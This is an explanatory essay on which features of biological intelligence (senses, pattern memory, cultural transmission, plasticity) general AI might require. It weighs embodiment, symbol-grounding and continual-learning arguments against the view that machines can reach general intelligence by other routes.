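# Which features of biological intelligence general AI capability requires

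## What general intelligence and the four biological features are

General intelligence is the capacity to acquire and use skills across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Every undisputed example is an animal with several senses, a large memory for patterns and a brain that keeps changing with experience. Humans also grow up among others who pass on what they know. Researchers in AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind have not settled whether a machine would need the same features to be generally intelligent.

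In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős (OpenAI, 2026). Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n raised to the power 1 + δ such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof. OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported a newer model's results on ten more long-standing problems.

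Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, uses a model of the same general kind, but Anthropic tells users that each session "begins with a fresh context window". Suppose a user explains on Monday that the company puts the day before the month in dates. A new employee would need to be told only once, but the assistant will get this right on Tuesday only if the user or the assistant saved the correction in a file that the program loads at the start of each session.

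Whether such a system lacks something that general intelligence needs depends partly on the definition. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information, and leaves open what the system is made of and how it works. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level or above. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. That standard has ten components, one of which is the lasting storage of new information, so a system that keeps nothing from its experience falls short of AGI by definition. The standard leaves out touch and motor skill, so lacking a body does not by itself rule a system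 out. Bakshi's definition does not specify whether general intelligence requires lasting memory or a body.

### How a language model is made and used

The Tuesday problem comes from how developers build these systems. A large language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple processing units that are loosely inspired by nerve cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned from its training.

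The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, through the network. At each point the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining repeats this over a vast number of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and adjusts the weights to make them more likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer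 is right.

A model's weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen", after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise or criticism in a chat does not change them. The user's messages go into the context window, which is the text and other input the model can attend to at one time. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data. Some windows now hold one or two million tokens.

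A model can improve at a task inside that window. If a user pastes in a glossary of a company's abbreviations and two sample memos, the model will probably write the next memo in house style, even though its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. The improvement lasts as long as the glossary stays in the window. To keep information for longer, products store text outside the model and feed it back in later, as Claude Code does with its files.

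Developers can and do retrain models, but they decide when and on what. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe learning in current AI as "outsourced" to human experts and say that models learn essentially nothing once deployed. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni similarly wrote in Google Research's *The sleep framework* in October 2026 that deployed models "remain largely static". Letting the weights change freely is not an easy fix, because training on new material can erase old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

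The AI systems people use today normally have frozen weights, but researchers have experimented with models that change their own. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a model with 27 billion weights had raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% by editing some of those weights. Each session started from the original weights, however, so the gains did not accumulate, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication.

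### The four features

Writers on intelligence list different requirements for it. Bakshi's list has twenty-three entries. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute the highest human accomplishments to invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, as well as language. The four features below are easier to test than most items on such lists because they are narrower and each has a rough counterpart in present AI systems.

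*Sensory breadth* is the number, variety and richness of the channels through which a mind takes in the world. A dog on a walk reads its owner's gestures and posture, recognizes some spoken words, and spends much of the time sniffing the ground. The closest equivalent in AI is a multimodal model, which accepts several kinds of data. GPT-5 processes text, images and audio, and developers have begun to guide robots with models that take in sensor data. Sensory breadth is separate from embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, because a system could receive video from a thousand cameras without being able to move anything. It is also separate from grounding, the connection between a system's internal symbols and the things they stand for, although the senses are one obvious source of that connection.

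*Pattern memory* is a large store of patterns learned from experience, which a mind recalls when they resemble the present situation. An experienced birdwatcher can name a hawk after seeing its silhouette for half a second because the shape and wingbeat remind her of similar birds, without her having to run through a list of hawks. The closest equivalent in a language model is the knowledge in its weights, which Anthropic calls parametric memory and describes as a side effect of learning to predict text. That knowledge is spread across the network, with no separate slot for each fact. Documents in the context window are a different kind of store, more like papers on a desk.

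*Cultural transmission* is the passing of knowledge and skill between individuals and generations by imitation, teaching, language and records. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler with a new toy, who may copy what another child does with it or follow a caretaker's spoken instructions. Writing extends transmission further, because people can learn from strangers and from those who have died. Language models depend on that written record for most of their pretraining. Models can also learn from other models by distillation, in which developers train a "student" on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Claude Code's files arguably belong here too, because when the assistant writes down a correction on Monday and a new session reads it on Tuesday, this looks more like one worker leaving a note for the next than like one worker remembering.

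*Plasticity* is the capacity of a brain or network to be lastingly changed by experience. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to distinguish monkey faces. Between six and twelve months, they also get better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. An artificial network is highly plastic during training, when every example can change its weights, but it ordinarily has no plasticity after release. In-context learning resembles plasticity but lasts only for the session. Continual learning means learning lastingly from a stream of new experience without losing what one learned before, so a network that overwrites its old knowledge is plastic but does not learn continually.

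### Function and implementation

The note left for Tuesday also illustrates the difference between a function, which is what a system achieves, and an implementation, which is how it achieves it. Here the function is applying yesterday's correction to today's work. A brain does this by changing the connections between nerve cells. According to Transformer, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, adjusts slowly. A machine might apply the correction by changing its weights or by reading a text file.

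The vision scientist David Marr gave this distinction its best-known form in 1982. In Bakshi's summary, Marr separated the theory of a task, the algorithm that carries it out, and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Philosophers call a function multiply realisable when very different mechanisms can perform it. Addition is the standard simple example, since an abacus, a clerk and a chip can all do it.

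Intelligence is a harder case because the answer depends on how finely one describes the function. A file is enough if the function of plasticity is to apply a stated correction next time. It is far from clear that any file would be enough if the function is to become a better editor over two years through thousands of small corrections, most of which nobody could put into words. Two people who agree that only the function matters can therefore still disagree about whether a given machine has it. Anyone who claims that general intelligence requires plasticity needs to specify whether they mean the biological mechanism, an artificial counterpart, or the result, and how much of the result.

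### What "required" can mean

A claim that general intelligence requires some feature also needs to specify the kind of requirement. In the strictest sense, "general intelligence requires plasticity" means that no possible mind could be general without it, whatever the mind was made of and however long its builders worked. Fyshe (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, uses this sense of requirement when she asks what an AI would need at minimum to count as intelligent. Her answer is memory, learning, generalisation and adaptability. Wikipedia stores a great deal but does not learn from it. A regression model, a formula that a computer fits to data, stores, learns and generalises to new cases, but it lacks adaptability because it performs only one task. Fyshe does not claim that her four conditions are sufficient, only that it is hard to imagine an intelligent agent that fails one of them. A single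 real counterexample would refute a claim this strong, and perhaps an imagined one would too.

Often people mean only that no system built by known methods could be general without the feature. This is a claim about engineering at a particular date, so a new training method could make it false without changing anyone's understanding of what minds are.

People who say general intelligence requires a feature may also mean only that the feature makes it quicker or less expensive to achieve. A learner with many senses might have better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. A learner with text alone might reach the same level after reading more than any person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Because budgets are finite, the feature could still determine which systems get built, but a system that succeeded without it would not contradict this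 version of the claim.

The dispute over continual learning mixes different questions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that its absence from language models was a "huge huge problem", a major bottleneck to truly general intelligence that would not be removed in the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. The publication Transformer contrasts their view with that of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who holds that models stuck at roughly their current level without continual learning would still have a transformational impact. But Patel's claim, on its most natural reading, is that present methods will not soon yield a general system, while Mowshowitz's is about how much a system can change the world, so they could both be right. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, does disagree with Patel, because he expects continued scaling to produce something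 indistinguishable from the way humans learn. Their disagreement is about known methods, and neither needs to hold any opinion on what is possible for minds in general.

### One evolutionary history

The strict claim is the hardest to establish because the evidence varies so little. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and Bakshi describes a field that works from a sample of one. Counting the more intelligent animals enlarges the sample. Chimpanzees shape tools for catching ants and termites, sometimes before they begin to use them, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. The ancestors of crows and chimpanzees diverged long before either made tools, so the two are partly separate cases. But both inherited nerve cells whose connections change with use, several senses, and a body that needs food.

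To learn whether general intelligence requires a feature, researchers would want to compare minds that have it with minds that lack it. They cannot do this when every known case has the feature. Every general intelligence so far has had blood, for example, but nobody infers that an intelligent machine needs it. A feature may be present because general intelligence depends on it. It may equally be present because animals needed it to find food and avoid being eaten, or because evolution, which can only modify what already exists, had no alternative available.

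Bakshi responds by keeping a property on the list only if its absence would stop a system from being general across some non-trivial class of domains. That is the right criterion, but it doesn't specify how to show that a property meets it. Since there is no second family of minds to examine, the case has to rest on an argument about why a mind without the feature would fail and at what, on people and animals that partly lack the feature, or on attempts to build a system without it. Language models are such attempts, but they are not an independent sample of possible minds, because they learned mostly from text written by people who had all four features.

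## The view that general intelligence needs these features

The requirement view is that general intelligence needs some or all of the four biological features themselves. Few researchers claim that it needs all four. Most argue for either embodiment, which includes the senses, or continual learning, and several offer this only as a hypothesis. They say very little about pattern memory, probably because language models clearly have a lot of it.

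### Every agreed example has a body

The simplest argument for requiring a body is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have one. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists, roboticists and AI researchers. They add that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is on a continuum with that of humans. They therefore hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. They count even a simulated creature as embodied if it senses its simulated world, acts on it in a continuous loop and keeps its identity over time.

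They call humans and animals "proofs by existence", but an existence proof shows only that something is possible. Dolphins show that considerable intelligence can arise in a body, but no number of embodied species could prove that intelligence requires one. The argument also depends partly on the broad definition of intelligence they prefer, which is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Organisms that survive and reproduce already have bodies. If general intelligence means the capacity to acquire and use skills, the link to a body needs a separate argument.

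Defenders have a good reply to the comparison with blood, which every intelligent animal also has. An animal's body shapes what it learns, and nobody thinks blood does that, although it feeds the brain. Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington who took part in the workshop, points out that a brain receives input from the outside world only through the body and changes that world only through muscles and other actuators. How an animal moves determines what it senses next. Fellous and colleagues add that an agent that explores its surroundings meets rewards and punishments that guide its later behaviour. The inference therefore rests on a feature that every known case has and that visibly contributes to intelligence in each.

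That makes embodiment a sensible bet for someone deciding what to build. It does not show that every possible mind needs a body, because something else might make the same contribution.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make the firmer claim that even abstract planning depends on physical detail, since a planner can't choose a feasible route without knowing the overhead clearance or how much weight the floor will bear. They reject the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics and not to AGI, because the same reasoning could also exclude vision and language, until only abstract planning remained.

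Much of their essay, however, concerns what would convince people that a machine had reached AGI. No agreed test exists, and they expect most discerning researchers to remain unconvinced until an AI system has controlled a robot in the real world, without a script, for a long time. They may be right about the researchers, but a system could have general intelligence before it passed such a test, just as a driver can drive before passing a road test.

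### Abstract thought and the circuits for movement

A more detailed argument starts from how human thinking evolved. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people think with circuits that first served perception and action. Their account centers on the world model, which represents hidden states of the environment and predicts how they change, both on their own and when the agent acts.

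Proponents' best example is navigation. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells fire when the animal is at particular locations. Grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex fire at many locations, which form a hexagonal lattice and give the rat something like a coordinate system. Experimenters taught rats to hold down a lever while a tone changed in pitch and release it at a target frequency. During this task, some place cells and grid cells fired at particular frequencies.

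Something similar happens in people. Volunteers learned how competent and how popular various fictional characters were, then used this knowledge to judge them. Those judgements can be pictured as movements across a map with competence on one axis and popularity on the other. Activity in the volunteers' entorhinal cortex rose and fell six times over the full circle of directions, as expected from a hexagonal grid.

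Pezzulo and colleagues extend the pattern to other systems. Motor circuits help people imagine actions and infer what others intend, and Broca's area, which helps put movements in sequence, also plays a key role in language. They conclude that in humans, language attaches to world models that already exist. For example, a child has handled things that break before learning the word "fragile". Developers of robot models often work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and action.

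One argument holds that a machine that starts from language lacks the foundation for general intelligence, because human abstract thought grew out of perception and action, and nothing else can supply what they supplied. The evidence supports the first premise fairly well but the second much less. Evolution had to reuse circuits that animals already had, whereas an engineer can start elsewhere. Grid cells can be active before an animal first navigates, which suggests that the animal inherits much of the structure and then calibrates it through action. A designer or a training procedure might also supply what genes can.

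Pezzulo and colleagues concede most of this. They say nobody yet knows which aspects of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and they allow that active and passive learners may arrive at similar representations of some domains, such as space. Fellous and colleagues cite the octopus as evidence of continuity, but it isn't a stage on the way to humans. Like the toolmaking crow, it is better evidence that intelligence can evolve more than once.

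### Symbols defined by other symbols

A model trained only on text has processed the word "fire" near "heat", "smoke" and "danger" many times, but it has never sensed a fire. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself, as opposed to the people who read its output, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. He was responding to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had proposed in 1976 that a suitably organised symbol-manipulating system has everything it needs for general intelligent action. As Bakshi recounts, Harnad compared such a system to a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which someone who knows no Chinese can look up word after word and find only more Chinese.

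Applied to language models, the argument has three premises:

1. Symbols connected only to other symbols have no meaning for the system that uses them.
2. A model trained on text alone has only symbols of this kind.
3. General intelligence requires symbols that mean something to the system.

It follows that no model trained on text alone can be generally intelligent, however large it is.

The second premise no longer applies when developers also train a model on images. In Bakshi's account, Harnad answered in 2024 that this only produces a Chinese–image dictionary, because the model receives the images as statistical encodings too. But Fellous and colleagues note that the retina does significant processing and encodes what it passes on, so brains also work from encoded signals. If encoding alone ruled out meaning, people's words would have no meaning either. A defender of the argument therefore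 has to find some other difference between an eye and a camera. The most likely one is that an animal can move, see how the signal changes, and so check its guesses against the world.

The third premise is harder to defend if general intelligence is a capacity to acquire and use skills, because a system might perform the tasks without understanding anything in Harnad's sense. Bakshi responds that ungrounded systems fail systematically when a task requires reference to the real world. This is a prediction about performance, so experiments can test it, although Bakshi considers it unsettled whether training on more kinds of data would prevent these failures. Even if he is right, a system needs only a connection to the things its symbols stand for. Bakshi denies that a body is necessary or sufficient for that connection, since a machine could get it through non-biological sensors.

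### What present networks leave out

Brains also have many features that artificial networks lack. Fellous and colleagues describe chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust whole circuits at once, and suggest that a machine could use similar signals to determine when something is worth learning. They also propose combining connections that change quickly with others that change slowly, so that a system can adapt without losing stable knowledge. Many signals in the brain run back from higher areas to early sensory areas. During sleep, the brain consolidates recent memories with little damage to older ones. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the brain-research company Numenta, gives a shorter list: learning by rewiring, sparse representations (in which only a few of many cells are active at once) and embodiment.

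Proponents argue that machines will need the parts of the brain that present networks omit, because brains are the only design known to produce general intelligence and networks fall short at the functions those parts serve. It is hard to know which parts matter, because brains also contain much that keeps cells alive or saves energy. Fellous and colleagues themselves want engineers to begin with a concrete hypothesis about why a brain structure makes an animal resilient, and they warn against copying it for its own sake. Tobi Delbruck, an engineer at ETH Zurich who attended the workshop, says that in his experience "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back", because ordinary digital chips kept improving.

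The argument works best for lasting memory, because brains do it well and networks are known to fail at it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It is much weaker for glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Fellous and colleagues list these cells as underexplored but don't name a failure that adding them would fix.

### A design for learning by watching and acting

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design based on the comparison with animals. Its System A learns from observation by predicting parts of its input from other parts, much as a language model predicts the next token. System A handles large datasets well, but it cannot choose which data to seek and struggles to distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns from action by trying something and adjusting to the result, as infants do when they learn to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs a great many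 attempts.

Systems A and B can each make up for the other's weakness. A's predictions let B plan ahead, so B needs less blind trial and error. B's actions give A more useful data and can reveal causes that A would miss by only watching.

Language models already do some learning from observation, in pretraining, and some from action, in reinforcement learning. But engineers decide when to switch from one to the other. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, that would make this decision instead. It would monitor signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and use them to switch the learner between observing, acting and replaying memories. System M itself would stay fixed throughout the learner's life, like an inherited instinct about when to explore.

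Dupoux and colleagues propose building all three together by copying the relation between evolution and development. A set of parameters, φ, acts as a genome and specifies M and the starting states of A and B. In an inner loop, M controls A and B as they learn from an environment over one simulated lifetime. In an outer loop, an algorithm adjusts φ to improve a score calculated over the whole lifetime. Each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point, so the method would need millions of lifetimes. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away.

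They call autonomous learning essential for AI that works reliably in the real world, which is a weaker claim than saying general intelligence requires it. They also say builders need not reproduce the full complexity of living organisms. Their proposal therefore gives much more support to requiring what plasticity achieves in animals than to requiring the biological mechanism.

### Bakshi's list and its predictions

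Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, has made a more systematic attempt to establish what general intelligence requires. He started with thirty candidates and kept twenty-three. Each had to be necessary, not already covered by another entry, at a distinct level of description, and supported by at least two independent traditions of research. Bakshi draws his evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. His list includes embodiment, cultural transmission and "layered learning", in which new knowledge transforms older knowledge without replacing it. Layered learning is close to plasticity.

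Bakshi's central claim is that these requirements do not reduce to one another. He adapts it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in 1974 that psychology and economics do not reduce to physics, because the same psychological or economic property can be realised in many different physical ways. Bakshi argues that a system could ground every symbol perfectly and still know only what tends to occur together, not what would happen if it intervened. Another system could reason flawlessly about causes without having a body, and a creature with an ideal body could live outside any culture. He concludes that neither a single architectural advance nor any amount of scaling alone can produce AGI.

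The premises don't support such a strong conclusion. Height and weight are different properties, but feeding a child increases both. One training method might likewise improve both grounding and causal reasoning. Evolution gave humans many of the capacities on the list through one process of selection. Fodor's argument also fits poorly with the requirement view, since a property that many mechanisms can realise is unlikely to be one that only biology can supply.

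Unlike most writers on this subject, Bakshi says what would prove him wrong. He makes five predictions and gives a result that would count against each.

| Bakshi's prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Progress in symbol grounding will not carry over to causal reasoning. | Scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten model families in the same twelve months. |
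| Cultural transmission and institutional intelligence (taking part in rule-governed organisations) will vary together more closely than either does with causal reasoning. | Causal reasoning correlates with cultural transmission as strongly as institutional intelligence does, across at least ten model comparisons. |
| No single advance will bring proportional gains on embodied and non-embodied tasks within one model generation. | One model gains on both, within a factor of two, using the same weights and no task-specific training. |
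| Training that aligns each agent's incentives with the group's will improve coordination. | A comparable model trained on human feedback coordinates as well or better over at least five repeated evaluations. |
| No single innovation will bring gains on several requirements at once. | One innovation brings significant gains on three requirements across at least two levels, and two independent groups review the result. |

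These predictions mostly concern whether progress on one requirement brings progress on another, and none tests whether a requirement is necessary. If a system with no body learned unfamiliar tasks of every kind, embodiment would not be a requirement, but all five predictions could still hold. The correlations would also be hard to interpret. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better on many tests at once, so scores for grounding and causal reasoning could rise together without either ability helping the other. Bakshi asks for comparisons across model families because related models share data and ancestry, but separate families also differ in size and budget.

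The evidence on transfer is more mixed than he suggests. He writes that advances in language models have not produced advances in the control of bodies, yet several models that now control robots build on pretrained language models. Pezzulo and colleagues explain this design choice partly by language models' ability to capture broad regularities that support learning in other modalities. Bakshi objects that such robots acquire concepts from language before they have a body, which reverses the order of human development. This shows that the robots acquire concepts differently from humans, but only a task that they cannot learn would show that the difference matters.

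Bakshi is more cautious about the individual features than his overall conclusion suggests. He writes that the claim that a disembodied system cannot achieve general intelligence "goes beyond the available evidence", and defends a weaker one, that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures which training on language alone cannot. He finds it harder to show that a general intelligence must take part in cultural transmission than that it needs the products of that transmission, and he leaves open whether layered learning is necessary at all. By his account, the case for necessity is stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment, and a machine might acquire symbol grounding or causal reasoning without any biological part.

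## The view that these features are one route among several

The one-route view is that the four features are how evolution produced general intelligence, but that machines may reach it without them. Someone who holds this view can accept that the features made animals intelligent, and even that engineers would do well to copy some of them, while denying that every generally intelligent system must have them. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues took a position close to this in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019). They thought the AI of the time fell far short of many animals, but saw "no principled reason" why artificial systems could not be as complex as generally intelligent animals.

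### Judging a system by what it does

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the usual version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but said nobody need worry about it if a machine could still play the game well.

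Turing also argued that the material doesn't matter. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century, was to be purely mechanical, but with enough time and storage it could have done any calculation that an electronic computer can do. Brains and modern computers both use electricity, but Turing concluded that this similarity is superficial and that people should look for "mathematical analogies of function". He added that one digital computer, with enough storage and speed and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Brains change continuously, so applying this to them requires assuming that a close enough approximation of a brain would be just as intelligent.

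Philosophers later argued that mental states are multiply realisable. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that a human and an octopus could both be in pain although their nervous systems have little in common, so pain can't be one kind of brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that such examples describe the brain states in more detail than the mental states. Described in equal detail, octopus pain might differ from human pain as much as the two brains do. Their reply has less force against the claim that general intelligence is multiply realisable, because the usual definitions of general intelligence are deliberately coarse. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define it only as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

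A bigger gap in the argument is that intelligence could run on a different material and still need the same features. Suppose a computer imitated a whole human brain, nerve cell by nerve cell, and turned out to be as intelligent as the original. This would prove that intelligence doesn't need living tissue. But the imitation would still have connections that change with experience and a large memory for patterns, and it would need some input to stand in for the senses. Multiple realisability makes it reasonable to look for a general intelligence that lacks one of these features, but it does not show that such an intelligence is possible.

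Turing considered a machine that lacked some of these features. He suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. The machine might have no legs or eyes, but he thought Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education needs only some means of two-way communication. Keller still had touch, and her teacher spelled words into her hand, so her case shows that a mind can do without some senses but doesn't show that it can do without all of them. Turing's child machine also learned from a teacher, so he kept plasticity and cultural transmission in some form.

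Even a sound argument about what is possible may be of little use to engineers. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton recalled a 1970s dispute between John McCarthy, who favoured programming computers with symbols and rules, and the mathematician James Lighthill. McCarthy argued that symbolic methods could compute anything computable, and Lighthill answered that they could not do it efficiently. Hinton believes both men assumed that computers would not become a million times faster, and he thinks Lighthill was right under that assumption.

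### Limits that machines do not share

Another argument for the one-route view is that some features of human intelligence evolved in response to human limits, and a machine without those limits may not need those features. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, names three such limits: time, computation and communication. He derives from them several properties associated with intelligence, including rapid learning and a culture that accumulates knowledge. People have only a few decades in which to learn and use a skill, so learning from few examples is valuable. They also can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so each generation has to learn from the last through speech, demonstration and writing.

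Learning to drive is an example of a skill that poor sample efficiency makes expensive for a machine to acquire, but not impossible. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 hours of supervised driving before she could get a licence. The model that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. No person could learn that way, but a company can pool the experience of a whole fleet.

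Hinton has developed the point about copying furthest. He starts from the fact that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. Their chips are made precisely and use a lot of energy so that the same program runs the same way on different machines. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a model that runs on such computers "immortal" because, if they are destroyed, its owner can load the stored weights onto others.

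The alternative is analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages. No two analog devices behave identically, but a learning algorithm could use the peculiarities of the device it runs on. The device could also use very little power. A brain works in roughly this way on about 30 watts. But what the algorithm learns works only on that device, so it is lost when the device fails. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation. One person's connection strengths would likewise be useless in another person's brain, because the nerve cells and their connections differ.

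A mortal system can pass on what it knows only by having a younger system imitate its outputs. Education does this in people, and Hinton describes it as slow and painful. Digital copies have a faster method. Suppose N copies of a network start with the same weights, w, and each reads different documents. Copy number 1 calculates a change to the weights, Δ₁, that would improve its predictions on its own documents, copy number 2 calculates Δ₂, and so on. The system then averages the changes and gives every copy the same new weights:

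w(new) = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Each copy has learned something from all the documents, although it read only its own share. This works because the copies started out identical, so a given weight does the same job in each. Two networks that started with different random weights would usually store knowledge differently, and averaging their weights would ruin both. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton imagines 10,000 copies sharing a trillion weights and contrasts this with the limited amount people can share through language. He believes this sharing explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

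An opinion article in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), objects that released language models don't learn from their conversations, so their copies can't pool experience in real time. This is a fair correction to the impression Hinton sometimes gives, since developers normally average weight changes only during training. The article also raises the possibility that one copy's experience favours raising a weight while another's favours lowering it. That is less of a problem, since training deals with such conflicts constantly. Opposing changes partly cancel, and the average keeps what helps across the data as a whole.

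Hinton's contrast is a good reason to think that machines don't need imitation and teaching to pass on knowledge, although the text that chatbots learned from was a product of human culture. But it doesn't suggest that machines can do without plasticity, because copies that couldn't change their weights would have nothing to share. Hinton told On the Media that machines could think without any sensory or motor experience, but that an intelligent system is much easier to build if it has sensory input.

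Some researchers think biological limits are helpful in themselves. *Less is More* (2025) notes that the brain's small energy supply restricts how much a person can hold in mind at once and how fast nerve cells can fire. The paper treats this as a design principle, because a brain with little capacity has to find simple, efficient ways to represent information. Pothos and Widdows mention research suggesting that a limited working memory helps people learn in complex domains. But if a limit helps, an engineer can impose it on a machine, for example by making a network compress its input. Machines are also limited by resources including electricity, chips and training data. If these become scarce enough, engineers may need solutions closer to the brain's.

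### The bitter lesson

Computers did become more than a million times faster, and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers repeatedly failed to allow for this. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods which make use of more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He gives four examples:

- In chess, most researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves.
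- In Go, researchers again tried to avoid search by using human knowledge. Success came 20 years later from search combined with learning, including learning from games that programs played against themselves.
- In speech recognition, systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical models in the 1970s.
- In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed methods, such as looking for edges, in favour of neural networks that learn from images.

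In each field, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then slowed and a more general method did better. Hinton supports the speech example in his Edinburgh interview, where he recalls that Allen Newell, a leading advocate of symbolic AI, was troubled that a crude statistical model had beaten elaborate symbolic systems. Hinton thinks the crude model won because it had a learning algorithm.

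This history is a reason not to assume that a machine must work as people do. However, Sutton's criticism is too narrow to cover the four features. The losing systems contained researchers' theories about how they themselves played chess or recognized words, and having many senses or a brain that keeps changing is not such a theory. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows, and learning is what plasticity gives an animal. His essay therefore supports the one-route view against people who want to copy the contents of human thought, but it doesn't help show that a machine can stop learning.

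The winning systems also still contain human design. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied that this is human ingenuity too, since people designed the networks to recognize an object wherever it appears. All four of Sutton's examples are also narrow tasks. Shevlin and colleagues observe that programs like the one that mastered Go couldn't apply their skill to anything else, which taught researchers that playing Go doesn't require general intelligence. Language models have since become far broader than those programs, so the objection about narrowness is now somewhat weaker.

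Sutton does not think larger language models will be enough. He ends his essay by calling for agents that can discover as people can, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models mimic people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever also doubt that scaling is sufficient, although it finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Sutton treats human knowledge as one route among several, but he comes close to treating continual learning as a requirement.

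### Aeroplanes and birds

People who hold the one-route view often compare intelligence with flight. Aeroplanes have no feathers and don't flap their wings, but they fly faster than any bird. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the comparison in their standard AI textbook and point out that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that could pass for pigeons.

Natural examples can be a poor guide to what an ability requires. A bird's wings both hold it up (lift) and drive it forward (thrust). Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley proposed separating the two, with fixed wings for lift and a separate device for thrust. Flight does not require flapping, even though every animal capable of sustained powered flight, including birds, bats and insects, flaps its wings.

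Aeroplanes have no feathers, but they do have wings. They stay up by pushing air downwards, as birds do, and the Wright brothers got the idea of twisting the wings for control partly from watching birds. Applying the comparison to intelligence requires knowing which biological features are dispensable, like feathers, and which are necessary, like wings. Plasticity could be either. Engineers can answer this question for flight because aerodynamics explains lift in any object that moves through air, but nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence.

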